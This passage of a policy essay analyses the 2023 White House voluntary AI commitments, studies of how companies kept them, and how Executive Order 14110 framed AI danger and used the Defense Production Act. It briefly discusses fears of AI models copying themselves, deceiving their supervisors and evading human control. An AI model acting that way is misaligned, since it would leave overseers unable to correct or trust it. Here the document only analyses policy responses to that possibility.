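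The self-replication item is better evidence that the White House accepted the warnings than most of what officials said publicly that summer. Someone who thought AI could never escape human control would have had slightly less reason to ask companies to look for self-replication. The difference is only slight because programs that copy themselves are also an old security problem. Computer worms have spread across networks for decades, and a hacker might want an AI model that could do the same. The companies might also have suggested the item themselves, in which case it would be better evidence of their fears than of the White House's.

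The list also helps test whether the White House reframed the warnings selectively. The White House widened the warning by listing discrimination beside biological weapons and self-copying, but it kept the most alarming part. It left out the word "extinction" and did not say which danger mattered most. Only for bias did the fact sheet cite AI's "track record" as evidence of how insidious and prevalent the harms were. It could not cite one for self-replication because nobody had seen a model do this in the real world.

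The companies that joined in September agreed to a slightly looser version, in which they would attend to each danger "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The change is reasonable, since a company that only makes images has little reason to test whether its model can help someone make nerve agents. But it left each company to decide what was relevant, and sometimes the only way to learn whether a model has a dangerous ability is to test for it.

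### Which models the promises covered

The White House included a scope clause in the July promises. Where the promises mentioned particular models, the clause limited them to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of models already released. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, concluded that the promises would apply only to the next generation of models.

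Suppose that one of the seven companies that made commitments in July released a language model in October 2023 about as strong as GPT-4. Because the model did not exceed the frontier, the company had not promised to red-team it, guard its weights before release, or publish a report on its abilities and limits. It had still promised to do the things that did not depend on a particular model, which were to join a forum for sharing safety information, support research on safety and societal risks, work with other companies on standards for marking AI content, and support education about AI.

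The bug bounty is harder to classify. Companies could set one up for systems within scope or add "AI systems" to an existing program, but the White House did not specify whether those systems also had to exceed the frontier.

Exempting such a model is reasonable if the main fear is that a stronger AI will have abilities nobody has seen before, since a model no stronger than GPT-4, which people had been using since March, probably adds little danger. The pause letter used almost the same threshold, covering systems more powerful than GPT-4. But its signatories wanted labs to temporarily stop training those systems, while the companies promised only to test them before major releases.

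The exemption makes less sense for harms that do not depend on a model's overall power. A model much weaker than GPT-4 can reject job applicants because of their race, and a specialized model might be unusually good at biology and poor at everything else. Neither would be "overall more powerful" than the frontier. The White House also did not say how to measure overall power.

It is also unclear what "current" meant. If the frontier stayed where it was in July 2023, the promises would cover more and more models as the industry improved. If it moved with each new release, the promises would apply only to models that took the lead, and a company that always stayed slightly behind could keep releasing models without testing them.

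The September companies agreed to a different clause in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which covered any generative model more powerful than the signing company's best existing model. If a September company whose best model was far weaker than GPT-4 released one that matched it, all the promises about particular models would apply, although a July company could release an identical model without being bound by any of them. This closed the gap for companies that trailed the leaders, but the leaders had signed the earlier wording, and OpenAI kept that wording in the copy on its website, *Moving AI governance forward*.

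### When the promises would end, and who would check

The companies said they intended to keep the promises until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". This clause spared them from following two overlapping sets of rules and showed that they and the White House expected regulation. But it did not specify whose regulations would count or who would decide whether they covered enough. If Congress passed a law on safety testing alone, a company might argue that all its promises had lapsed, that only the one on testing had, or that none had. The order's compulsory reports, which came three months later, overlapped with the promises about testing and model weights but not with most of the others. President Donald Trump revoked the order in 2025, but this did not undo the promises, as Wang and colleagues point out.

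The White House named no auditor, set no date for companies to report on their progress and announced no penalty. Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, said the government would use "every lever that we have" to enforce the commitments, but also said it needed legislation. *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (Michigan Public, 2023), the NPR report that quoted him, found no exact plan for holding companies to account. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that a company could still face legal risk for breaking a public promise. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, can act against companies that deceive consumers. But it would have to show what the company had promised, which would be difficult with a promise as vague as "protecting children".

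*Bravo to AI Companies That Agreed to Voluntary Commitments!*, a letter in the DeepLearning.AI newsletter the week after the ceremony, argued that most of the commitments were so vague that the companies could declare success without doing much new. It singled out the promise to mark AI-generated content as concrete enough to test the voluntary approach.

### How far the companies kept them

Wang and colleagues checked whether the companies had kept their eight promises, which the White House had not arranged for anyone to do. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the White House's wording, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. Two of the four researchers independently answered every question for all sixteen companies, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole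 team settled the rest by discussion.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The July companies averaged 69% and the September companies 45%. The scores also differed widely from promise to promise:

| Promise | Average score | Companies with full marks |
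|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | 2 |
| Sharing information | 53% | 2 |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | 0 |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 34% | 3 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | 14 |
| Public reports on models | 64% | 1 |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 1 |
| Helping with society's challenges | 35% | 0 |

Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, and eleven scored zero. In some places the study gives a higher average for this commitment, 23%. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which receives full marks in the detailed tables and zero in the summary, and the commitment ranks last with either average.

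The score for marking content is high partly because half the companies made no audio or visual models and passed without doing anything. The eight that did make them still averaged 84%, and only Apple scored zero. The voluntary approach therefore did fairly well on the one promise that the newsletter letter had proposed as a test.

The red-teaming scores matter more to anyone worried about extinction. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of testing for every danger on the White House's list. A year after the July ceremony, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that two of the largest signatories, Microsoft and Meta, did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves. This is the test most closely connected to loss of control. Meta replied that it did not test for self-replication specifically, but did assess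 whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which could be a precursor.

A company with a low score may still have kept its commitments. Apart from the promised public reports, the companies had mostly not agreed to publish evidence of what they did. The figure for model weights is especially hard to interpret, because a company that describes its defenses in detail may help thieves get past them. Some companies that scored zero may have had good security that they didn't disclose, while others built few models and had little to protect.

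The scope clause also complicates the results. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024 without first checking whether it exceeded the industry frontier. The July wording may have exempted some of those models from several of the promises.

Wang and colleagues also scored generously in places, giving credit for a helpful step even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety groups, while noting that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

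A company could also meet a commitment with weak measures. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies, told Transformer that a bug bounty excluding many problems with models would still arguably comply. The programs at Google, Microsoft and Meta, for example, excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for bypassing a model's safeguards. Transformer also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal testing of a new model, GPT-4o, in one week. According to a whistleblower, the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch.

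It is harder still to tell whether the promises changed anything. Many companies were already red-teaming their models in July 2023, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), another law firm's summary. The most likely effect of the promises is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched five days after the ceremony, where they had promised to join a forum of this kind. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and the six members have the six highest scores in the study. But companies that already cared about safety would have been more likely both to join and to score well, and the four founders probably began planning the forum before the ceremony.

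### Whether the promises still bind

The companies that have spoken about the promises since Trump returned to office have said they still follow them. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, published an email in which Amazon said it continued to invest in safety "in line with those commitments". In March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that the promises had disappeared from Anthropic's website. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the removal was not a substantive change and that "we continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments", according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

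The White House promises of 2023 have become less prominent. In the July 2026 version of its Transparency Hub, Anthropic matches its safety practices to the pledges they are meant to fulfill. For testing and risk assessment, it names a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies and the commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but not the 2023 promises. The later pledges cover much of the same ground, so the omission is not a renunciation, but it suggests that a company can stop organizing its work around a promise without withdrawing it.

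Companies can also rewrite pledges they made on their own. A 2026 newsletter, *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, reported that Anthropic had dropped a pledge never to release catastrophically harmful AI, and argued that leading companies were weakening their safety commitments as the profits at stake grew. That pledge was separate from the White House commitments, which the government had no more power to enforce.

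### Whether voluntary promises show a lack of urgency

American law requires drugmakers to test a medicine before they sell it, even though no medicine threatens the human species. If officials believed that AI did, it seems strange that they let AI companies choose whether to promise any tests. Brandie Nonnecke, a technology policy researcher at Berkeley, told Tech Brew (2023) that the "elephant in the room" was America's continued reliance on voluntary measures while the European Union was preparing to pass a comprehensive law.

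Competition strengthens the objection. David Evan Harris (2024), who had worked at Facebook's parent company, told a Senate committee that when one company tries to be responsible, a less responsible one takes its place. He recalled that Facebook had reduced viral videos in people's feeds in 2018, and TikTok then won the audience for them. He called the White House promises "positive steps. But not enough." With a danger like extinction, one careless company could harm everyone, and companies outside the sixteen had not made these promises.

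Some critics thought the companies had too much influence over the process. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory, told NPR that people with a financial stake in AI should not be leading the conversation, and the political economist Victor Menaldo said that big, established firms like this kind of agreement because they can shape it to suit themselves. If these critics are right, the modest terms may reflect what the companies were already willing to do. The privacy group EPIC called for enforceable rules from Congress and federal regulators in its statement *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023).

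The administration called the promises "only a first step" toward binding obligations in July and a "bridge to government action" in September, and Vice President Harris later described them as a minimum. Zients defended the promises on grounds of speed, saying officials had learned from social media that "we've got to move fast", and he also wanted Congress to give the government experts and the authority to regulate. An Associated Press report that Fortune carried on the day of the ceremony likewise described the promises as an immediate way to address risks while the longer effort to pass laws continued. Without waiting for Congress, Biden brought leaders of all seven companies to the White House less than three months after the May meeting.

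The voluntary nature of the commitments does not prove that officials did not accept the warnings. Roe distinguishes between agreeing that a threat exists and agreeing to extraordinary means, and the lack of compulsion bears mainly on the means. Leaders of the Center for AI Safety strongly supported the commitments even though they had just warned publicly that AI might cause human extinction, so a person can believe in the danger and still welcome a voluntary first step.

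Speed is a weaker defense of the terms themselves. Without a new law, officials could still have asked for a narrower exemption, a date for reporting back, an outside auditor or a promise not to release a model that failed its safety tests. Biden could also have required reports from some AI companies in July without Congress, using the Defense Production Act as he did in his October executive order. But drafting that order took time, and companies facing stricter terms might have refused to sign. If officials asked for more and the companies refused, the weak terms are evidence of the companies' bargaining power and little evidence of what the White House believed.

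## Risk or threat: how Executive Order 14110 described the danger

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three months after the first companies made their voluntary commitments. The order was much broader than the commitments, with instructions on subjects ranging from biological weapons to visas for scientists. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) contains the text and a covering letter to Congress. The drafters could choose their words more carefully than a press secretary answering a question about extinction, so the text is good evidence of which dangers the administration wanted to address and whom it wanted to protect.

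### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

Officials who fear that terrorists will make a deadly virus could respond in three ways. In threat framing, they name a terrorist group, warn that it is about to attack and ask for powers to hunt it down. In risk framing, they point out that laboratories buy synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, and ask the suppliers to check every order, whether or not anyone has found a group planning an attack. In ordinary politics, they treat the checks as one more cost to science and look for a compromise between safety and cheap research.

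*Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012), an article on the politics of climate change, distinguishes threats from risks by the kind of cause people worry about. A threat is a direct cause of harm, such as terrorists, while a risk is a condition that makes harm possible, such as the unchecked sale of DNA. People who see a threat want to defend themselves, while people who see a risk take precautions over a long period.

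Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation*, used a similar distinction to study how Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands prepare for a changing climate. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapted their scheme for AI:

| | Threat framing | Risk framing | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How officials describe the danger | Direct harm to the survival of something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm | A problem that people can measure and adjust |
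| What they try to do | Defend against an outside threat | Govern better and build resilience | Get the most benefit by trading one good against another |
| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy | Precautions and safety margins | Compromises |

Scholars disagree about whether risk framing is a kind of securitization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think it is, and call it risk-based securitization. Corry thinks it is separate, with its own advantages and dangers. Corry's usage fits better with a definition of securitization based on survival, because someone who checks DNA orders need not believe that anyone's survival is at stake. Under that definition, an executive order written in the language of risk is evidence against securitization. The language does not show whether the government took an extraordinary measure, since officials can describe a danger calmly and still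 use unusual powers against it.

Risk framing can also lead to large and expensive policies. *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens* (Mees and Surian, 2023) drew on 19 Dutch policy documents and interviews with seven policymakers and experts, and found signs of risk framing in policy on water but not on heat or drought. The Netherlands has a special law on flooding, a commissioner to carry it out and a fund of about €1.25 billion a year until 2032. So if Biden described AI as a risk, that would not mean he thought the danger was small.

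### What Biden said was in danger

Biden opened the order by writing that AI "holds extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". He warned that irresponsible use could worsen fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, take away workers' jobs and power, stifle competition and, last in his list, endanger national security. He wrote that the speed of AI's progress compelled the United States to lead "for the sake of our security, economy, and society".

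Biden also wrote that AI reflects the principles of the people who build and use it, and the data that goes into it. This is almost the opposite of Yudkowsky's fear that a superhuman AI would not share its makers' principles, because nobody knows how to give it any. If Biden was right, making sure that responsible people build and use AI would make it safe, but if Yudkowsky was right, even they could build an AI that kills everyone.

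After the statement of purpose come eight principles, and the order has one main part for each of them. Between them they describe a wide range of victims and dangers:

| Principle | Who or what is in danger | From what |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | National security, critical infrastructure | Dangers in biotechnology and cybersecurity, misuse, tampering with models |
| Innovation and competition | Small developers, inventors, artists | Dominant firms that control chips, computing power and data |
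| Workers | American employees | Surveillance, worse jobs, disruption |
| Civil rights | People already denied equal opportunity | Discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare |
| Consumers | Patients, borrowers, students, passengers | Fraud, mistakes, bias |
| Privacy | Personal data, free speech | Systems that extract and link sensitive information |
| Government use of AI | People who depend on federal agencies | Careless use, lack of expertise |
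| Leadership abroad | The rest of the world | Worse inequality, threats to human rights |

Most of these are present harms or the usual business of government. Only the principle on safety and security covers anything close to the dangers in the May statement, and even that one is written in terms of testing, monitoring and labeling.

*By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, goes through the order line by line and counts 150 separate requirements for federal bodies. About two thirds are in the parts on safety, innovation and the government's own use of AI. The paper classes 23 of the requirements, or 15%, under safety testing, critical infrastructure, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers combined. Almost as many (21, or 14%) are about hiring and keeping AI experts in the federal government.

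The researchers point out that requirements vary greatly in size. Writing a library of job descriptions for data scientists counts as one requirement, and so does evaluating whether AI could help someone make a nuclear weapon.

Deadlines may be a better guide to what officials thought was urgent. They applied to 90% of the requirements in the safety section, compared with 64% in the civil rights section and 50% in those on workers and privacy. Stanford HAI suggests this may show how urgently the White House wanted information about AI's security risks. But it is easier to set a deadline for a report on biological weapons than for the ongoing enforcement of civil rights law. Stanford HAI adds that some agencies may already have started the work, and that officials may have been rushing to finish before a new president could revoke the order.

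### Words that Biden did not use

The words "existential", "extinction" and "catastrophic" do not appear anywhere in the order. Nor does "humanity".

Legal style may explain some of this, since an agency can act more easily on an instruction to test for biological hazards than on one to prevent extinction. But the order also contains less technical language. In the statement of purpose, Biden praised the "creativity, diversity, and decency of our people" and wrote that AI's progress called for the "highest urgency". He did not mention the scientists' warnings there, although a sentence about them would have created no legal difficulty.

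Mees and Surian used a checklist of words that tend to mark each framing. "Existential", "emergency", "survival" and "extraordinary" point to a threat, while "resilience", "precaution" and "risk management" point to a risk. By this checklist, the order is mostly about risk, though word lists can mislead. Biden used "extraordinary" to describe AI's potential, good and bad, and in the name of a visa category for people of "extraordinary ability", but neither use refers to extraordinary measures.

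The order describes a threat most clearly in the parts about foreign hackers. Biden tied its rules on foreigners who rent American computing power to a national emergency that President Barack Obama had declared in 2015 over cyberattacks. In his letter to the Speaker of the House, Biden wrote that malicious cyber activity still posed "an unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country. The law on such emergencies requires this finding, so the phrase is partly standard legal wording. Biden also applied it to hackers, who he feared might use American computers to train AI for their attacks. He did not declare an emergency over AI itself.

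Biden's instructions on biological weapons show risk framing more clearly, and they closely match the example of DNA sales. He told the White House science office to set up a framework within 180 days to encourage sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers. Within another 180 days, agencies that fund biological research were to require the scientists they funded to buy only from sellers that followed the framework. The Department of Homeland Security would then test whether the screening worked. These steps were meant to make a weapon harder for anyone to build, with or without AI, and did not depend on finding a terrorist.

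### The definition of a dual-use foundation model

The closest Biden came to the scientists' warnings was in a definition. The order's strictest duties, which required companies to report to the government, applied to makers of "dual-use foundation models". To count as one, a model had to meet several conditions:

- Its developers trained it on broad data, generally by a method called self-supervision, in which a model learns from raw data without people labeling it.
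- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the learned numbers that include its weights.
- People can use it in many different contexts.
- It is very good, or someone could easily make it very good, at tasks that could seriously endanger security in general, "national economic security", or the public's health or safety.

Executive Order 14110 gave three examples of such tasks. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Or it might permit "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation.

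A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against using its dangerous abilities. A chatbot capable of explaining how to make nerve gas would still count if its safeguards blocked the explanation. This is typical risk framing. People can bypass a model's safeguards, or remove them if they have its weights, so the drafters considered what a model could do if the safeguards failed.

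The examples about weapons and cyberattacks involve people using AI to hurt other people. The example about evading control involves an AI system deceiving the people who supervise it, which was one of the main worries of the scientists who signed the May statement. This example is the best evidence in the order that officials took loss of control seriously, because they would have had little reason to put it beside nuclear weapons in a legal definition if they had thought it was science fiction.

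The order does not specify, however, who would be evading control. A model that "permits" evasion might itself hide its behavior from its developers, or it might help a criminal hide from the police. The first reading is more natural, since "human control" is an odd phrase for policing. It also fits the order's reporting requirements. Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run for several dangers, including "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". The companies had agreed in July to look for this last danger.

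Even on this reading, the definition covers only part of what people mean by loss of control. It mentions deception and obfuscation, but an AI system could also escape control openly, by acting faster than people can respond or by controlling something they depend on. The definition also does not specify how bad the result might be, so it would cover a system that fooled its supervisors whether that system went on to disrupt the banks or to kill everyone.

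The rest of the order also gave much less attention to the example about control. Biden devoted one subsection to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers and another to critical infrastructure and cybersecurity. He told the Department of Energy to build tools for detecting whether AI could produce nuclear, biological and chemical hazards, along with threats to infrastructure and energy. He told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to create ways of measuring harmful abilities, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity. He gave no agency a similar assignment to study AI that evades human control. The institute's guidance on red-teaming dual-use foundation models could have covered it, because the order's definition of those models mentioned it, but Biden did not specifically ask for that.

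### From humanity to national security

The May statement warned of human extinction, while the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model is mostly about national security, the national economy and public health. On its face, the thing under threat had changed from humanity to the United States.

This was partly because many of the powers Congress has given presidents exist to protect the nation. The definition's list of what might be in danger comes almost word for word from a 2001 law on critical infrastructure, which the order cites elsewhere. The drafters may simply have borrowed a phrase that government lawyers already knew. If so, the national wording is weak evidence about whether they were also worried about the rest of the world.

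Biden also did not treat AI mainly as a contest with another country, which Sears feared leaders would do when they put national security first. The order does not mention China. It directs officials to address the use of AI by "adversaries and other foreign actors", but this appears in instructions for a later memorandum on military and intelligence matters. In the principle on leadership abroad, Biden promised to promote AI safety with other nations, "including our competitors", and to make sure AI benefited the whole world.

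Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that a government that protects its own people from a dangerous model can protect everyone else too. The change matters more when the two goals conflict. An official might accept a treaty that slows down American companies if the goal is to protect humanity, but worry that it would let a rival catch up if the goal is to protect the United States.

The order therefore meets part of the definition of selective reframing, because it changed who was in danger. It changed the dangers themselves less. Biden kept a version of loss of control and added many other harms, but left out human extinction, the outcome that had made the warning so alarming.

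### Two attempts to measure the language

Reading a document for its tone leaves a lot of room for judgment, and two groups of researchers have tried to be more systematic.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells marked passages in their twenty-five texts with thirty labels, such as "risk", "threat", "regulation" and "adversary". They took the initial labels from securitization theory and added more after a first round of analysis. They then recorded how often they had used each label and which labels appeared together.

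The executive order was clearly closer to risk framing than a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. Of the labels assigned to the order, 42.24% were "risk", 20.32% were "regulation" and only 1.60% were "militarization". In the commission's report, "militarization" made up 10.67% of the labels and "regulation" just 3.34%, and the commissioners mentioned China 696 times.

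Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that this difference reflects the two bodies' jobs, since a commission on national security is likely to write about rivals. They also consider whether it reflects who was president, since most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term and risk framing was more common under Biden, but they find this evidence inconclusive.

They also argue that the order presents AI as exceptional because the government did not manage it in the same way as other risks that may appear less severe, and because the order explicitly mentioned an effect on national security. This is a weak test of exceptional treatment, since governments manage many risks in distinct ways and plenty of routine rules, such as those on who may work at a military base, mention national security. Rhinard and colleagues, by contrast, found that officials sometimes presented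 risk-based climate security policy as "business as usual".

The percentages are less precise than they look. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells do not report having a second person label the texts independently, so another reader might have produced different numbers. Some uses of "risk" also reveal little about how officials saw the danger, such as the order's repeated mentions of the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide the National Institute of Standards and Technology published before the warnings. Both researchers worked at the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which funded the study, though it is not obvious that this would have made them see the order as milder than it was. The gap between the order and the commission's report is too wide for small errors to close.

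The other study covers more countries but has less to do with the order. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official texts on AI from the United States, the European Union and China between 2023 and 2025. They moved a window of fifteen terms along the texts and recorded which terms appeared together within it. They then scored each pair by how often the two terms shared a window compared with chance. A score of 0 means the terms appeared together no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always appeared together.

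The best-connected term in the American texts was "risk", which was linked to about 39% of the other terms. In the European texts it was "high risk", a legal category that brings special duties, and in the Chinese texts it was *anquan*, which means both safety and security. The words most closely tied to safety were "robustness" (0.383) and "reliability" (0.342) in the American texts, "health" (0.517) in the European texts and "stability" (0.242) in the Chinese texts. "Threat" was among the twenty terms closest to safety in the European and Chinese texts, but not in the American ones.

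Guo and Zhang conclude that American officials turned abstract threats into technical problems and treated safety as a matter of how well a system works. This would support the view that Executive Order 14110 was mainly about risk, but their conclusion covers a set of American texts, and the order is the only one they name. The most frequent term in those texts is "automated system", which appears 209 times. The order rarely uses it, so most of those uses must come from other documents. One may be the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, where it is the standard term, although the Blueprint came out in 2022, before the period they studied.

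The American scores for safety also appear to depend on very little text. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in 15 windows. A window of 15 terms that moves forward one term at a time will include a single use of a word 15 times, so each score seems to come from one use of the word near "safety". The American results may still accurately reflect the general style of policy documents, but they are poor evidence of how Biden's order described the danger.

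### Too much about speculative dangers, or too little

Reed, who led the work on the order, had said his job was to lose sleep over both known problems with AI and crises that sounded like science fiction. People concerned mainly with one kind of danger could find reasons to think he had given too much weight to the other.

Labor and civil rights groups had pressed the White House to concentrate on harms that AI was already causing. Jeff Caruso made a similar case about AI policy in general in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in April 2024, calling for regulations for "the real risks of these applications and not fictional ones" (quoted in Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells). Someone who agreed with him could point to the verbs in the order. Biden told the commerce secretary to "require" reports from companies developing powerful models, some of which did not yet exist, but he only "encouraged"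 two regulators to consider using their powers against bias in mortgages and property valuations, which was already hurting people.

The best reply is that Biden chose the weaker verb for legal reasons. The two regulators were independent agencies, which presidents do not normally command, and the order's definition of an agency excluded them. Biden gave firm instructions to the departments he controlled. He told the housing department to issue guidance on software that screens tenants, and the labor department to issue guidance on discrimination by federal contractors that use AI for hiring. He told the agriculture department to make sure that people who lost benefits because of an automated decision could appeal to a person. Stanford HAI lists civil rights among the subjects with the most requirements. It is hard to argue that the order neglected present harms, though guidance is arguably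 a weak remedy for them.

People who feared extinction had a different reason to be disappointed. Biden did not order the halt to large training runs that Yudkowsky and the pause letter's signatories had wanted, and the reporting duties did not let the government stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model. The day after he signed the order, scientists from the International Dialogues on AI Safety published a statement from a meeting in Britain, the first of three that, according to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, called for countries to act together to protect humanity. The statements repeatedly use the word "catastrophic", with an urgency that the two researchers did not find in American government documents.

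Biden's defenders could reply that he lacked the power to do much more without Congress, and that a government needs to know what companies are building before it can decide what to forbid. Several of his instructions could have led to stronger rules later. For example, the Department of Homeland Security had to recommend ways to regulate or oversee the training and release of AI models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction.

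This is a good answer to people who wanted a ban, but it does not explain why Biden asked for so little research on loss of control. He ordered a study of AI and biological weapons from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, and he needed no new law to order one on AI that deceives its supervisors. Officials may have thought the danger was too remote, or may not have known whom to ask. The Department of Energy had worked on nuclear weapons for decades, but no agency had comparable experience with machines that might try to escape human control.

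## Extraordinary measures, tested on the Defense Production Act reporting duties

Executive orders mostly give instructions to officials, but Biden's order on AI also placed duties directly on private companies. *The AI Executive Order*, a November 2023 client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, called this noteworthy. The makers of the most powerful AI models had to tell the government what they were training, how they protected it and what dangers their tests had found.

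Biden demanded this under the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 after the Korean War broke out. The government had already used the DPA to question many other industries, so using a wartime law on software companies in peacetime may be less extraordinary than it sounds. Scholars also disagree about what makes a measure extraordinary.

### Three ways to define an extraordinary measure

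Under the most demanding definition, a measure is extraordinary only if the government breaks the normal rules. Critical Legal Thinking explains that, for the Copenhagen School, such measures go beyond "the constraints and control of the legal and political system". A president's seizure of AI companies' computers without legal authority would meet this definition if the public allowed it because people feared for their lives.

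Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, traces this view to the jurist Carl Schmitt. On Schmitt's account, the executive decides alone whether there is an emergency and what to do about it. Floyd thinks that few governments now respond to threats this way, and that democracies usually find a legal route. For liberal democracies, she therefore counts a measure as exceptional if any one of these things happens:

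- The legislature passes new laws to govern the crisis.
- The government gains new emergency powers.
- The government uses its existing security agencies or emergency laws on an issue that is new, or that they have not dealt with before.

On this definition, anything a government can do under existing laws that are not emergency laws is ordinary.

A third approach is to ask what people thought at the time. Floyd notes that officials may consider a step extraordinary because they have never taken it before, while scholars consider it ordinary because existing law allows it or because others do it routinely. Opinions can also change, so airport searches that annoyed one generation of passengers may seem normal to the next.

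Floyd does not think securitization requires an extraordinary measure to succeed. In her view, someone with the power to act must first identify a threat that justifies a response. That person, or someone under their orders, must then change what they do and justify the change by pointing to the threat. The threat need not be to anyone's survival, and no audience has to agree. She argues that security is whatever the people responsible for it make of it, so scholars should not impose their own standard.

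This test is very easy to pass. A mayor who warned about burglars and hired two more police officers would probably pass it. Floyd expects the objection that she has erased the line between securitization and ordinary politics, and replies that this troubles only scholars who think they understand securitization better than the people who practice it. Her reply does not help determine whether Biden did something unusual about AI. But her condition about justification is useful, because a measure is a response to a threat only if the government took it because of that threat.

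### What section 4.2 required

The reporting duties are in section 4.2 of the order. In the White House's text, Biden gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a potential dual-use foundation model or had shown that it intended to. The companies had to keep the government informed about three subjects:

- Their current and planned work on training such models, including how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers.
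- Who owned and held the model weights, and how the company guarded them against theft.
- How the models performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to make them safer.

The tests were to follow guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had not yet written. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any red-teaming they had done on four dangers: whether a model could make it easier for people outside governments to develop, acquire or use biological weapons; find and exploit flaws in software; use software or tools to influence real or virtual events; or replicate itself or spread.

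The order did not require companies to test whether their models could copy themselves, so a company that had never run such a test had no result to report. This was a significant gap, because a year after the July ceremony neither Microsoft nor Meta appeared to test for self-replication. Once the guidance was ready, companies would have to report how their models performed in tests based on it, which came closer to requiring them to test.

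Biden also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster (a large group of linked machines in a data center) to report its location and computing power. Developers need such clusters to train the largest models, so knowing where the clusters are tells the government where someone could be training a powerful model in secret. The pause letter had called for this kind of tracking, and few other parts of the order match one of its demands so closely.

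Both duties applied only above certain compute thresholds, which Biden set provisionally and told the commerce secretary to keep up to date.

Section 4.2 did not require a license to train or release a model, pause any training, or forbid any model, however dangerous. A company could report that its new model helped amateurs make a deadly virus and release it the next day without violating the section. At the signing ceremony, Biden had spoken of making companies prove that their most powerful systems were safe before anyone could use them. The text of the order was much weaker, because it did not define "safe" or assign any official to decide whether a company had proved it.

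### The Defense Production Act and surveys of industry

The best-known powers in the DPA let the president change what companies make. Under Title I, he can require them to fill certain orders before all others, as President Trump did when he directed General Motors and other companies to make ventilators during the COVID pandemic. Under Title III, he can use loans and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains miscellaneous powers, including one to block foreign investments that threaten national security, according to *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), a critical brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University.

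The Commerce Department relied on section 705, in Title VII, to require the AI reports, and explained why in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal. Section 705 lets the president demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony when "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to carry out the act. Congress specified that this power includes collecting information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Presidents had already delegated the power to the department, which passed it on to its Bureau of Industry and Security.

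Biden did not need to declare an emergency to use section 705 of the Defense Production Act. Mehra thinks he misused the act, but she quotes its stated aim of meeting defense needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". Morrison Foerster described Biden as relying on "emergency and war powers", which fairly describes the act's origins but not when section 705 can be used.

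Congress has also extended the act well beyond war. In 1950 "national defense" covered only military and atomic energy operations. Congress later added energy production, preparation for natural disasters and, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the protection of critical infrastructure. Gerald Ford used the act to speed up an oil pipeline in Alaska, Jimmy Carter used it to fund research on synthetic fuels, and Biden used it in 2022 to increase the supply of baby formula. When he signed the AI order, Biden presented the act as a law for urgent moments, but his earlier use of it for baby formula shows that a president could invoke it without believing that humanity was in danger.

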